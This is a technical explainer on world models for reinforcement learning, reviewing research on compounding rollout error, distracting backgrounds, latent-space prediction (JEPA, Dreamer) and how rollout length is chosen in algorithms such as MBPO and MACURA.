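Predictable events can look random to a model when its input images lack the information needed to predict them. In Space Invaders, the enemies move once every nine steps and stand still in between. Oh and colleagues found that a network given only the last four frames failed to predict when the enemies would move.

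In each nine-step cycle, there are six moments when the last four frames look the same, and the enemies move after only one of them. The prediction that minimizes squared error therefore leaves the enemies in place at five-sixths of their brightness. If the network instead predicts that they stay put, its next input again contains four identical frames, so the enemies never move in the rollout.

The recurrent network predicted the move better but was less precise about position. In one rollout, it placed the controlled object one or two pixels too far back in a corridor. The real object had reached a crossroads, so the next action moved it up, but the predicted object was still between two walls and kept going right. Within a few steps, the two sequences had nothing in common. Oh and colleagues suspected that a network can measure movement more exactly when it receives several frames together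 than when it relies on a compressed memory.

Modern transformers can use many more than four past frames. Kim's model, for example, receives the last 144 steps but nothing older. Realistic images don't guarantee good memory either. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* points out that a video generator can produce strikingly realistic futures and still be unreliable for control if it fails to preserve the hidden state. This failure is especially visible in long generated videos.

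### The cost of drawing the background

Generating images takes a considerable share of training computation. In *R2-Dreamer*, Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026) removed the decoder from DreamerV3 and instead trained the latent state to match features of the image. Their agent trained 1.59 times as fast and performed about as well on standard robot-control tasks.

A moving background makes the problem harder, because the model has to represent and predict something that has no effect on the task. In *StarWM*, Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated bodies and mechanisms that an agent learns to move. They replaced the plain background with real video, played either in order or with its frames randomly shuffled, and kept the physics and rewards the same.

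They also tested R2-Dreamer and their own model, StarWM, which tries to separate the agent from the scenery. An attention module selects parts of the image to enter the latent state. A second stream reconstructs the rest, and the model discards that stream during rollouts. The module learns where to look partly by working out which action the agent took between two frames, a question that the background does not help to answer. A variant, StarWM-R, also learns from the reward. Averaging the six final scores gives:

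| Background | DreamerV3 | R2-Dreamer | StarWM | StarWM-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 826 | not tested | 794 | not tested |
| Video in order | 165 | 574 | 437 | 538 |
| Shuffled video | 247 | 140 | 472 | 542 |

With video backgrounds, DreamerV3 lost 70% to 80% of its score, even though the agents had three times as much training on the ordered video as on the plain background. R2-Dreamer, which has no decoder, coped well when the video played in order but did worse than DreamerV3 on shuffled frames, so removing the decoder does not fully solve the problem. StarWM-R was the most consistent, at about two-thirds of DreamerV3's score on plain backgrounds. Each result comes from three training runs, and some varied widely.

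To find out what the latent states contained, Zhang and colleagues built a simpler test. Each image showed a coloured shape, covering between about 1% and 21% of the image, in front of random video frames. The agent's actions changed the shape, size and colour, while the position jumped at random and was useless for prediction. They then trained small networks, called probes, to recover each property from the latent state, immediately after encoding and after 15 steps of rollout.

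With DreamerV3, the probe identified the shape 69% of the time after encoding but only 29% after the rollout, where guessing would give 25%. Colour survived the rollout almost perfectly. This fits the area argument, since a wrong colour affects every pixel of an object, while a square and a pentagon of similar size differ mainly at the edges. DreamerV3 also recorded the useless position very precisely. With StarWM, the probe still identified the shape more than 99% of the time after the rollout.

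In a version with two objects, the probe identified the smaller object's shape from DreamerV3's latent state only 40% of the time, even immediately after encoding, and a dynamics model can't recover information that the encoder has lost.

*TaskSense* (Islam and Huber, 2026) found a similar pattern with a different remedy. The method masks parts of the image before the encoder receives it, and it too learns what to keep by predicting the agent's actions. Across six tasks, with five training runs each, random natural backgrounds cut DreamerV3's average score from 777 to 397 and TaskSense's from 708 to 490. TaskSense therefore did better with distracting backgrounds but worse without them. Its disadvantage without them was clearest when a simulated walker had to run, where it scored 474 and DreamerV3 scored 724. Islam and Huber describe the two as matching on nearly all the tasks without distractions.

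The harm varies greatly by task. In the same experiments, random backgrounds lowered DreamerV3's score from 977 to 966 on making the walker stand, but from 849 to 125 on swinging up a pole attached to a cart. In another of Zhang and colleagues' tests, a two-jointed arm had to reach a fixed target in front of ordered video. DreamerV3 scored 881, compared with 391 for StarWM and 789 for StarWM-R. StarWM struggled because the agent's actions do not move the target, so predicting actions did not train the attention module to include it.

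A similar failure occurred in a task with a ball and a cup, where the agent moves the cup directly and the ball only indirectly. StarWM scored about 100 with either kind of video and StarWM-R about 300, while DreamerV3 scored 965 on a plain background. Filters of this kind replace the bias towards large areas with a bias towards whatever the agent controls directly.

An object's small size alone is less harmful than one might expect from the pixel-loss argument. When Zhang and colleagues shrank the simulated body to a quarter of its area, DreamerV3 and StarWM learned about as well as before on plain backgrounds. With shuffled video backgrounds, however, StarWM's walking score dropped from about 850 to 350.

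Even on a plain background, an object can apparently be too small for a world model to capture well. Morihira and colleagues created DMC-Subtle, a version of the control tasks in which the crucial objects are much smaller. For example, the target for the two-jointed arm is a third of its normal size. They report that R2-Dreamer, which has no pixel loss, substantially outperformed the other methods on these tasks, although it only matched them on the standard ones.

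### How much of the difficulty comes from the images?

The cleanest test of how much difficulty images add would be to train the same world model on the same task twice, once from the true state and once from images. The background experiments allow a rough estimate. Scores in the control suite cannot exceed 1,000, and DreamerV3 averaged 826 from plain images in Zhang and colleagues' tests, so training from the true state could have added at most 174 points. Moving backgrounds lowered the score by 580 to 661 points, which means that on these six tasks they did far more harm than the use of images in itself.

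This estimate covers only the final score. An agent that received the true state might have learned from much less experience, and a policy can score well without accurate long rollouts. Errors can also compound without images, as they did in Lambert and colleagues' networks, which received the state directly.

Kim's study of scale also suggests that the complexity of a game's images is a poor guide to how hard the game is to predict. For each of 26 Atari games, Kim recorded 100,000 steps of play by a trained agent, with random actions mixed in, and fitted transformers of about 6 million to 300 million parameters, using the same encoder throughout. Kim then measured the prediction error on play the models had not seen.

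Larger models did better in 12 games. In six others, including Freeway, small models did about as well as large ones. In another six, larger models did worse because they fitted the recordings almost perfectly but generalized badly. In the last two, Pong and Qbert, the error fell, rose and then fell again as the models grew.

Breakout, with its plain black background, was among the games in which larger models did worse. Kim attributes this to the ball's motion, since a tiny error in its angle sends it on a different path and its speed changes abruptly depending on which bricks it hits. In Freeway, the cars fill the screen but move at constant speeds, so predicting the next frame is simple. These are after-the-fact interpretations, but they agree with the theory of compounding error.

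When one model was trained on all 26 games, increasing its size beyond a certain capacity no longer reduced accuracy in any game, up to about 1.2 billion parameters. In the four games that Kim compared, though, a model trained on just that game was still more accurate than a model of the same size trained on all 26.

Kim also trained policies entirely inside the best single-game models, using 32-step rollouts. In the median game, the policy closed 77% of the gap between random play and the agent whose play had been recorded. Model size mattered here too. In Amidar, policies trained in a 12-layer model did significantly better than those trained in a 48-layer one.

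Replacing the image with a list of objects avoids the pixel loss but requires choosing which objects to include. *Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested world models that received features of selected objects but no image. Performance dropped sharply when the list omitted the object that the player controls. Including more objects generally helped, but adding Breakout's brick wall could reduce performance, probably because the object tracker treated the whole wall as one object and was not sensitive enough to changes in individual bricks.

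Large video generators also struggle to keep track of objects. *RoboPhys-3D* (2026) reconstructs three-dimensional scenes from generated robot videos and checks whether the task's objects are where they should be. The best generator, Nvidia's Cosmos, reached 61% of the score of reference videos reconstructed in the same way. Reconstruction causes large errors of its own, so this relative score is more informative than the raw one.

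## Does it help to predict features instead of pixels?

A world model can encode one real observation and then predict only latent states, without generating images, as Ha and Schmidhuber's did in the Doom dream. Some newer models learn to predict an encoder's features for the next image instead of its pixels. Both changes reduce the computation needed for planning, and the second can also remove the need to predict scenery, but errors still compound with either one.

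### Inside PlaNet and Dreamer

In 2019, Hafner and colleagues introduced PlaNet, an agent that plans from images using a *recurrent state-space model*. The Dreamer agents use the same basic design. The latent state has two parts, a deterministic memory h and a random variable z, and the model has five learned components:

| Component | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent memory | previous h, z and action | current h |
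| Dynamics predictor | current h | distribution over current z |
| Encoder | current h and the real image | distribution over current z |
| Decoder | current h and z | image |
| Reward head | current h and z | reward |

When a real frame is available, the model draws z from the encoder's distribution. During a rollout there is no frame, so it draws z from the dynamics predictor's distribution.

The latent state has two parts, a random draw z and a memory h. Drawing z lets the model predict one possible future instead of averaging several. If the state consisted only of random draws, the model would have to copy every stored fact through a new draw at every step, and would gradually lose some of them. The memory h carries these facts forward reliably. Hafner and colleagues found that PlaNet needed both parts.

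The training loss penalizes errors in the decoded image, errors in the predicted reward, and any difference between the encoder's and the dynamics predictor's distributions over z. The last penalty trains the dynamics predictor to anticipate what the encoder will extract from the next frame, and discourages the encoder from recording unpredictable information.

The memory receives only the previous h, z and action, so generated pixels are never fed back into the model. If the decoder draws a slightly smeared ball, the next prediction is unaffected, but an error in h or z carries over. The pixel loss still biases the encoder towards large areas of the image.

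Predicting future states without generating images saves a lot of computation. In each round of planning, PlaNet compares 1,000 candidate action sequences of 12 steps each, so it predicts 12,000 states but generates no images. Dreamer trains a policy on sequences of states predicted in the same way.

### Predicting the next encoding

A *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA, has no decoder in its training loss. An encoder turns each image into a vector, called an embedding, and a predictor tries to match the embedding of the next image:

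$$\text{loss} = \|\,\text{pred}(\text{enc}(o_t),\,a_t) - \text{enc}(o_{t+1})\,\|^2$$

This loss has a trivial solution, which researchers call *collapse*. If the encoder outputs the same vector for every image, the predictor can output that vector too, and the loss is zero. Collapse can also be partial. In Pong, for example, an encoder could record the agent's paddle, which is easy to predict from the actions, and leave out the ball. Dreamer's reconstruction loss prevents full collapse because no decoder can produce different images from identical latent states.

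Under the theory of compounding error, a collapsed model also has an error bound of zero at any horizon, because its one-step error and Lipschitz constant in latent space are both zero. A low prediction error in latent space is therefore not evidence of a good model unless the latent state still contains the information that matters.

The simplest protection is to train the encoder first and then freeze it. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses DINOv2, an encoder that learned general visual features from a huge collection of images and represents each part of an image as a separate vector. The world model learns only to predict how these vectors change, so it cannot make the targets constant. The drawback is that the encoder cannot adapt to the task or discard features that planning doesn't need.

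Another approach trains the encoder but blocks the easiest route to collapse. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) computes the target embeddings with a second copy of the encoder, whose weights are a slow running average of the first copy's. A *stop-gradient* prevents the loss from adjusting the targets directly, so training has to move the predictions towards the targets. The constant solution still exists, but in practice training tends not to reach it, for reasons that are only partly understood.

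A third option is to penalize collapse directly. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty that pushes the embeddings towards a Gaussian distribution with equal spread in every direction. Testing this in 192 dimensions at once would be difficult, so the method projects the embeddings onto 1,024 random directions and checks whether each set of projections follows a bell curve. If the encoder has collapsed, every set is a single spike and the penalty is large. The only important setting to tune is the weight of the penalty, while PLDM, an earlier model that also learned its encoder from scratch, had six such weights.

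### Planning towards a picture of the goal

These models can plan without a reward function if someone supplies an image of the goal. The planner encodes the current image and the goal image, then searches for actions whose predicted final embedding is close to the goal's embedding.

In Push-T, for example, an agent has to push a T-shaped block into a given position. Maes and colleagues' planner samples 300 action sequences, predicts the outcome of each, and keeps the 30 that end closest to the goal. It then samples new sequences similar to those 30 and repeats this up to 30 times. Each prediction covers five environment steps, so a 25-step plan needs five predictions. The agent carries out the whole plan, looks at the new image and plans again.

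The goals were 25 steps away, and the agent had 50 steps to reach them. LeWorldModel succeeded in 96% of cases, DINO-WM in 92% and PLDM in 78%. These are averages over three training runs, each tested on the same 50 cases, so LeWorldModel's lead over DINO-WM amounts to two cases per run. LeWorldModel has a clearer advantage in speed. It represents each image by a single vector and plans in under a second, up to 48 times as fast as DINO-WM.

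DINO-WM did slightly better when a robot arm had to move a cube in a three-dimensional scene. Zhou and colleagues also tested it on ropes and piles of particles, and report that it improved on earlier models' success by 45% on average on their hardest tasks.

V-JEPA 2 is the largest test of the idea on real robots. Assran and colleagues first trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding parts of each clip and having the model predict the features of the hidden parts. They then froze the encoder and trained an action-conditioned predictor with 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. The model controlled robot arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data. Using one camera and goal images, it could grasp unfamiliar objects and put them somewhere else. However, the planner received intermediate goals, so the model did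 not have to predict a whole task in one rollout.

### LeCun's case, and the case for pixels

Yann LeCun, who proposed JEPA in 2022 and is a co-author of all three systems, argues that machines should learn how the world works largely by watching it. Most video contains far more detail than anyone could predict, such as the position of every leaf on a tree. A model that generates pixels has to account for this detail, while a JEPA can leave it out and concentrate on what is predictable, such as the path of a moving object. LeCun also expects more abstract latent states to make prediction easier over a range of time scales. Assran and colleagues argue that work on video generators has concentrated on visual quality and has shown only limited results in planning for real robots.

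One argument for predicting pixels is that a pixel loss guards against collapse, because the encoder cannot make its target trivial. It does this without a frozen encoder, a moving average or an assumption about how embeddings should be distributed. Such assumptions can fail. LeWorldModel, which assumes a Gaussian distribution, did worse than both DINO-WM and PLDM on the easiest task, in which an agent moves between two rooms. Maes and colleagues suspect that this simple environment has too little variety to fill a 192-dimensional Gaussian.

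Predicting pixels may also preserve details that a later task will need. Some important details are hard to predict, such as the colour of a distant traffic light. In LeWorldModel's test scenes, the model's prediction error rose sharply when an object suddenly jumped to another place, but not significantly when an object suddenly changed colour. This is helpful if colour is irrelevant, but would be a handicap for a robot that sorts objects by colour.

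In the cube task, probes could recover the position of the robot's gripper almost perfectly from LeWorldModel's latent state, but not its rotation angle. The correlation between the recovered and true angles was 0.21, compared with 0.92 for DINO-WM. DINO-WM's features were also trained without pixel reconstruction, so training this way does not necessarily lose such details. Whether the features keep them may depend more on how varied the encoder's training data was.

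In direct comparisons, world models have worked better without a loss for reconstructing pixels, at least in simple scenes. Adding one to LeWorldModel lowered its success on Push-T from 96% to 86%, perhaps because the encoder then recorded visual details that planning didn't need. Zhou and colleagues also found that their model did worse when they used the decoder's loss to train the predictor. But ordinary design choices can matter about as much, since enlarging LeWorldModel's predictor lowered its success to 87%. Reconstruction can also be the better choice in other settings, and DreamerV3 depends heavily on it.

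### Errors compound in latent space too

LeWorldModel's planner computes each latent state from the previous predicted one, so errors can compound in the same way as when predicting pixels. Only the measure of distance changes, from differences between pixels to differences between embeddings. Two images that differ in many pixels may have similar embeddings, and the reverse can also happen, so changing the encoder can make errors grow faster or more slowly.

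In *Cloning Deterministic Worlds*, Xia, Lu and colleagues (2025) asked whether long rollouts fail because of the latent states or because of the dynamics model. They used two mazes and a Minecraft map, seen from the agent's point of view. The maps were fixed and nothing happened at random, so each sequence of actions had only one correct video. They compared a standard model, whose latent states came from an autoencoder trained to reconstruct images, with an "oracle" of the same architecture that used the agent's true position and heading instead.

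Over 63 steps, the oracle's frames stayed almost perfect while the standard model's errors grew quickly. Both models predicted outside pixel space, so that alone did not prevent errors from compounding. In longer rollouts, the standard model often got stuck, generating views of a single coloured wall for thousands of frames. Xia and colleagues attribute this to the pixel loss giving similar latent states to walls that look alike, even when they are far apart in the maze. A small error can then move the agent from one wall to the other.

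Their remedy, GRWM, keeps the reconstruction loss but changes how the latent states are arranged. One new loss term pulls together the embeddings of frames from the same short stretch of video, and another pushes apart those from different recordings. The encoder also combines several recent frames. Errors grew more slowly than before with all three dynamics models they tried. In the larger maze, predictions were still accurate after 100 steps, and occasionally after 400. Probes also recovered the agent's position and heading more accurately, with the squared error falling from 0.106 to 0.058.

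Xia and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is the geometry of the latent space. Their oracle experiment shows that the dynamics model could handle these worlds if it had the right state, but it doesn't isolate geometry, because the true coordinates also contain information that a single view of a wall lacks. GRWM may also get some of that information by using several frames. It still performed much worse than the oracle, and it has not yet been shown to work in photorealistic or random environments.

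### Straighter paths through latent space

A latent state can contain the right information and still be hard to plan with. In the two-room task, probes recovered the agent's position from LeWorldModel's latent state as well as from PLDM's, yet planning with LeWorldModel succeeded less often. Such failures may occur because distance in latent space is a poor guide to how many steps remain. For example, two points on either side of a maze wall can look almost the same but be many steps apart.

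In *Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning*, Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026) tried to correct this by making the path of the latent state straighter. They added a loss that compares two changes over three consecutive frames: from the first embedding to the second, and from the second to the third. The loss is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between these changes, so it is zero when both point in the same direction. In the mazes, this made latent distance correspond much more closely to the length of the shortest route.

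Straightening also makes planning by gradient descent easier. Wang and colleagues proved this for linear dynamics, $z_{t+1} = Az_t + Ba_t$. Let δ measure how far A is from leaving the state unchanged, with δ below 1. The *condition number* describes how unevenly the planning loss responds to different changes in the actions, and gradient descent slows down as it grows. For a plan of K steps, it is at most

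$$\kappa(B)^2\left(\frac{1+\delta}{1-\delta}\right)^{2(K-1)}$$

where κ(B) is a similar measure for B. With δ = 0.1, the second factor is about 5 for a 5-step plan and 15,000 for a 25-step plan. With δ = 0.01, it is still only 2.6 at 25 steps.

They then tested the method with a gradient-based planner that replanned as it went. The encoder was either DINOv2 with a small trainable projector network on top or an ordinary image network trained from scratch. The table gives the percentage of goals reached in a medium-sized maze and in Push-T.

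| Model | Maze, 25 steps | Maze, 50 steps | Push-T, 25 steps | Push-T, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | 77 | 65 | 66 | 27 |
| DINOv2 with projector | 97 | 72 | 79 | 27 |
| The same, straightened | 99 | 88 | 85 | 24 |
| Encoder trained from scratch | 57 | 48 | 71 | 29 |
| The same, straightened | 99 | 99 | 91 | 33 |

In the maze, straightening nearly eliminated the performance gap between near and distant goals for the encoder trained from scratch. In Push-T, every model failed on most of the distant goals, even though they were only ten predictions (50 environment steps) away. Wang and colleagues blame compounding error, and some decoded rollouts from the failed cases were blurry or no longer matched the simulator. Contact probably makes Push-T harder, since the block moves only while the agent touches it.

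Some failures may instead come from the search. DINO-WM reached 66% of the nearby Push-T goals here, where the planner used gradients, but 92% in Maes and colleagues' test, where it used sampling. LeWorldModel's success rate fell from 96% to 26% when Maes and colleagues replaced sampling with plain gradient descent. Success rates therefore depend on the planner as well as the world model.

Straight paths do not guarantee slow error growth. Timor and colleagues prove that paths become nearly straight if the change per step varies only slightly between nearby latent states. However, if the latent state grows by 10% at each step, its path is a straight line, but any error in it also grows by 10% per step.

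Straight paths did not guarantee successful planning on the cube task either. *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (2026) reports that LeWorldModel had the straightest paths of the models compared, despite its lower planning success.

### A test on quadrotors

*SkyJEPA* (Rao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied the joint-embedding idea to a four-rotor drone. The model's input is half a second of estimated positions, velocities and orientations, together with the motor forces. Because the input includes no images, the paper tests whether predicting in latent space helps even without the difficulties of vision.

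The researchers trained SkyJEPA in simulation on 20,000 flights, varying properties such as mass and drag, and used the same protection against collapse as LeWorldModel. To measure how much errors compound, they divided the error of a rollout by the error the model makes when it receives the true past states. After 60 steps, or three seconds, this ratio was about 2.4 for a model that predicted the next physical state directly, and 1.4 for SkyJEPA, so SkyJEPA's errors still compounded, but more slowly. Part of the improvement may come from the training procedure, because SkyJEPA learned from 20-step rollouts, while the usual loss for direct prediction covers a single step.

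A controller needs positions and angles, so another network has to convert the latent states into them. Rao and colleagues compared a plain network with a "physics-inspired" one, which calculates motion from basic equations and learns only corrections to the accelerations. They also tested a latent model that learned by reconstructing the physical state.

| Model | Position error | Orientation error |
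|---|---|---|
| Direct prediction | 8.80 m | 53.4° |
| Direct prediction with a physics penalty | 7.12 m | 49.1° |
| Reconstruction, plain network | 6.82 m | 45.2° |
| SkyJEPA, plain network | 5.56 m | 40.2° |
| Reconstruction, physics-inspired network | 1.53 m | 5.3° |
| SkyJEPA, physics-inspired network | 1.43 m | 4.7° |

Most of the improvement came from the equations of motion. With them, the reconstruction model did almost as well as SkyJEPA. Rao and colleagues did not combine direct prediction with the same equations, so it is unclear how much the latent space contributed to the final accuracy. The near-tie is also weak evidence about pixels, because reconstructing 18 physical quantities is much easier than reconstructing an image.

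The model worked outdoors without any training on real flights. On a circular course, the average position error was 0.24 m, compared with 0.39 m for a controller using direct prediction. On the fastest course, at speeds of up to 7.2 m per second, the errors were 0.45 m and 0.61 m, respectively. In these flights, the controller predicted only 15 steps ahead, or 0.75 seconds, and kept replanning from new measurements.

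## Why do agents use short rollouts, and when do longer ones win?

Planning less than a second ahead was enough for SkyJEPA's controller because it followed a flight path that specified where the drone should be at every moment. Most reinforcement learning tasks have no such path, and a short rollout in Pong often ends before either player scores. The agent therefore has to bootstrap, using a value function to estimate how good the rollout's last state is.

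### A few predicted steps and then an estimate

The agent picks a state from its recorded experience and uses the model to predict k steps under its current policy. It then adds up the predicted rewards and the value function's estimate for the final state:

$$\hat{R} = \hat{r}_0 + \gamma \hat{r}_1 + \dots + \gamma^{k-1}\hat{r}_{k-1} + \gamma^k V(\hat{s}_k)$$

If the reward is the same at every step, the predicted rewards make up a share of 1 − γᵏ of the total. With γ = 0.99, the split is:

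| Rollout length k | Share from predicted rewards | Share from the value function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 99% |
| 15 | 14% | 86% |
| 100 | 63% | 37% |
| 200 | 87% | 13% |
| 500 | 99% | 1% |

A 15-step estimate therefore depends mostly on the value function. If the value function is 10 points too high, the estimate is 8.6 points too high with a 15-step rollout and 3.7 points too high with a 100-step rollout. A longer rollout reduces this error but adds more model error, both in the predicted rewards and in the final state.

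If every rollout began at the start of an episode, an agent would need 800 good predictions in a row to practise step 800 of a task. A *branched rollout* starts from a recorded state, which may itself come from step 800, so a few good predictions are enough however long the task is. Sutton's Dyna used the one-step version of this idea.

### How MBPO works

Janner and colleagues built an algorithm called Model-Based Policy Optimization (MBPO) around branched rollouts. They tested it on simulated robots, with state vectors as input instead of images. It repeats four steps:

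1. Train an ensemble of neural networks on all the real experience so far. Each network predicts a Gaussian distribution over the next state and the reward.
2. Act in the real environment with the current policy and record what happens.
3. Pick recorded states at random and roll the model forward k steps from each, using the current policy. A randomly chosen network from the ensemble makes each prediction.
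4. Use the predicted steps to update the policy and the value function.

MBPO trains its policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), a model-free method that learns a policy and a value function together and rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied. Because the model can generate a lot of new data, MBPO can make 20 to 40 updates per real step, more than model-free methods can usually make without becoming unstable.

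On a four-legged robot called Ant, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 real steps as SAC did after 3 million. The extra updates alone do not explain such gains. SAC learned only slightly faster when Janner and colleagues gave it a similar number of updates on another robot, but no data from the model.

Even one predicted step can add useful information, because the model can predict what would follow the current policy's action in a state where the recorded action came from an older policy.

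### What the theory recommends

Janner and colleagues derived two bounds for branched rollouts. As before, h is the effective horizon, $\epsilon_m$ is the model's one-step error on the old policy's states, $\epsilon_\pi$ is the difference between the old policy and the new one, and $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward. If $\eta^{\text{branch}}$ is the return computed from the branched rollouts, then their Theorem 4.2 gives

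$$\eta \ge \eta^{\text{branch}} - 2\,r_{\max}\,h\,\big[\gamma^{k+1} h\,\epsilon_\pi + (\gamma^k + 2)\,\epsilon_\pi + k\,(\epsilon_m + 2\epsilon_\pi)\big]$$

The terms containing a power of γ arise because the rollouts start in states the old policy reached. They shrink as k grows, because more of the behaviour then comes from the new policy. The last term is the penalty for using the model, and it grows by the same amount with every step.

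Going from k to k + 1 steps subtracts $\gamma^k\epsilon_\pi$ from the expression in brackets and adds $\epsilon_m + 2\epsilon_\pi$. The amount added is always larger, so the bound is best at k = 0, where the agent doesn't use the model at all.

This happens because the bound makes a very pessimistic assumption about how the model performs under a new policy. It adds $2\epsilon_\pi$ to the model error, as if the model could be completely wrong whenever the new policy acts differently. But when Janner and colleagues measured the error under new policies, it rose much more slowly if the model had plenty of training data. Their Theorem 4.3 therefore uses the error under the new policy, $\epsilon_{m'}$:

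$$\eta \ge \eta^{\text{branch}} - 2\,r_{\max}\,h\,\big[\gamma^{k+1} h\,\epsilon_\pi + \gamma^k\epsilon_\pi + k\,\epsilon_{m'}\big]$$

Now an extra step improves the bound as long as $\gamma^k\epsilon_\pi$ is greater than $\epsilon_{m'}$. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the policies differ by 10%. With a model error of 9%, the best length is 11 steps, and with an error of 5% it is 69. If the error is 10% or more, the best length is again zero.

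Janner and colleagues avoid testing every new policy by approximating $\epsilon_{m'}$ with a straight line that starts at $\epsilon_m$ and rises with the policy difference. The first bound in effect assumes a slope of 2. The model is worth using only if the slope is below 1.

Both bounds describe a trade-off between an imperfect model and outdated experience. Neither includes error in the value function, which also affects an agent that bootstraps. Janner and colleagues used the second bound as a reason to try short rollouts, and found the best length by experiment.

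### What happened on Hopper

The main test of rollout length used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, in episodes of 1,000 steps. The best schedule gradually raised the rollout length, k, from 1 to 15 during training. Keeping k at 1 throughout preserved much of the benefit. With 200-step rollouts, the model was still accurate enough to use, but the policy did worse than with shorter ones. With 500-step rollouts, the predictions were too inaccurate for effective learning.

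Short rollouts also seemed to prevent model exploitation. A trained Hopper policy earned similar returns in the model and in the real environment, and for the other robots the model tended to underestimate the real return. In Ha and Schmidhuber's learned model of Doom, by contrast, policies scored far better than they did in the real game. Janner and colleagues suggest that a short rollout gives the policy fewer chances to exploit the model's mistakes.

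One-step rollouts can teach a robot a 1,000-step task because bootstrapping passes information backwards. If one state leads to a high reward, its value rises, then the value of the state before it rises, and so on. Over many updates, the value function combines separate one-step predictions into an estimate of rewards far in the future.

Errors spread in the same way. If every one-step target is too high by 0.01, each inflated value raises the target for the state before it. With γ = 0.99, the value function settles at 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1 point too high. Errors still accumulate over a long horizon with short rollouts, but short rollouts keep the model close to real states, where its predictions are usually better.

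### Other ways to combine a model with a value function

While MBPO adds the predicted steps to the training data, *value expansion* uses a rollout to calculate a better training target for a real step. The agent starts from a recorded state, predicts H steps, and trains the value function towards the sum of the predicted rewards and the estimated value of the last predicted state. Feinberg and colleagues introduced this approach in 2018. Buckman and colleagues' STEVE, from the same year, combines targets from several rollout lengths, weighting each according to the model's uncertainty.

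Janner and colleagues found that adding value expansion to SAC improved learning on Hopper, and that a single predicted step was again surprisingly competitive with longer rollouts. Adding value expansion to MBPO did not improve results in early tests.

The Dreamer agents also avoid choosing a single rollout length for their targets. They use the *λ-return*, which mixes the estimates from every length up to the end of the rollout. Leaving aside the possibility that the episode ends, its definition is

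$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\big[(1-\lambda)\,V(s_{t+1}) + \lambda\,G_{t+1}\big]$$

with G equal to V at the last predicted state. When λ = 0, the agent bootstraps after one step. When λ = 1, it adds up the rewards of the whole rollout before bootstrapping. Values in between give a weighted average.

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes DreamerV3, which uses 15-step rollouts with λ = 0.95. At the start of a rollout, the full 15-step estimate gets 49% of the weight and the one-step estimate gets 5%. The weighted average length of the estimates is just under 11 steps. The discount factor of 0.997 gives an effective horizon of 333 steps, so if the reward were constant, the predicted rewards would contribute only about 3% of the λ-return and the value function would supply the other 97%.

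DreamerV3 therefore depends heavily on its value function. To keep it accurate, Hafner and colleagues train it on recorded experience as well as on rollouts, which helps in environments where rewards are hard to predict. They also keep its output close to that of a slowly changing copy, because a network that learns from its own estimates can become unstable. DreamerV3 learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings. It was also the first agent to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch without human data, even though a 15-step rollout covers only a tiny part of that task.

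Agents that plan at decision time can also use short rollouts if a value function estimates the later rewards. TD-MPC2, an agent that plans in latent space, scores each candidate action sequence by its predicted rewards over a few steps plus the estimated value of the final latent state. In Pong, with a good value function, even a four-step planner could choose the plan that brings the paddle closer to where the ball will arrive. However, a new goal requires a new value function.

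### Stopping where the model is unsure

MBPO's rollouts all have the same length at any given point in training, even though the model may be much more accurate in some parts of the state space than in others. In *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues (2024) introduced MACURA, an algorithm that instead decides when to stop each rollout by comparing the predictions of an ensemble of networks at every step. If the networks disagree too much, MACURA discards the uncertain step and ends the rollout.

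Disagreement is useful because the networks are trained on different samples of the data. Their predictions tend to be similar where there is a lot of data and to diverge in unfamiliar regions. In a test on a pendulum, the states where the networks agreed were largely those where the model was accurate.

The threshold adapts during training. MACURA starts many rollouts at once, measures the disagreement after the first step, and finds the level that 95% of them stay below. The threshold is the average of this level over the training so far, multiplied by a factor the researcher chooses. Errors can still add up over many fairly certain steps, so rollouts are also limited to ten steps.

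MACURA learned faster than MBPO on most of the simulated robots and often ended with a better policy than SAC. Part of this advantage came from exploration noise, which MACURA added to its actions in the real environment and standard MBPO did not. Removing the noise made MACURA considerably worse on a simulated humanoid.

A loose threshold for stopping rollouts led to model exploitation, as expected. Surprisingly, a very strict one also made learning unstable. Frauenknecht and colleagues suspect that strict stopping left too little variety in the predicted data, so the value function overfitted. Short rollouts can therefore harm the value function even though they protect the agent from model error.

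### When short rollouts inflate the value function

This danger is greatest in *offline reinforcement learning*, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't test its estimates in the real environment. If it could, it might try an action it had overrated, receive a lower reward than predicted and correct the estimate.

Suppose a one-step rollout ends in a state that is not in the recordings and that no other rollout continues from. The agent never trains its value function on that state, so its estimate there is little more than a guess. Policy improvement favours actions that lead to states with high estimates, even when those estimates are too high. Bootstrapping then copies the inflated values into earlier states, and the cycle repeats.

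Sims and colleagues (2024) called this the *edge-of-reach problem*. It can occur even if the rollouts follow the true dynamics, so a better model would not necessarily fix it. A longer rollout can fix it by passing through the state, which gives the value function a training target there. It also discounts any remaining error in the final value more heavily. With γ = 0.99, that error shrinks to 53% of its size after 64 steps and to 0.6% after 512.

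Most offline methods control overestimation through pessimism, for example by subtracting a penalty from the reward when the model is uncertain. Many also use very short rollouts. MOPO, for example, typically uses one to five steps. NEUBAY, the algorithm Ni, Derman and colleagues present in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, instead has no uncertainty penalty and continues rollouts for as long as the model seems reliable.

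NEUBAY trains 100 networks, which represent different environments that could have produced the recordings. Each rollout uses one network throughout. It starts from a recorded state and the history leading up to it, and the policy has a memory, so the agent can learn to infer what kind of environment it is in. The rollout stops if disagreement among the networks exceeds its highest level in the recordings, and otherwise continues to the end of the episode.

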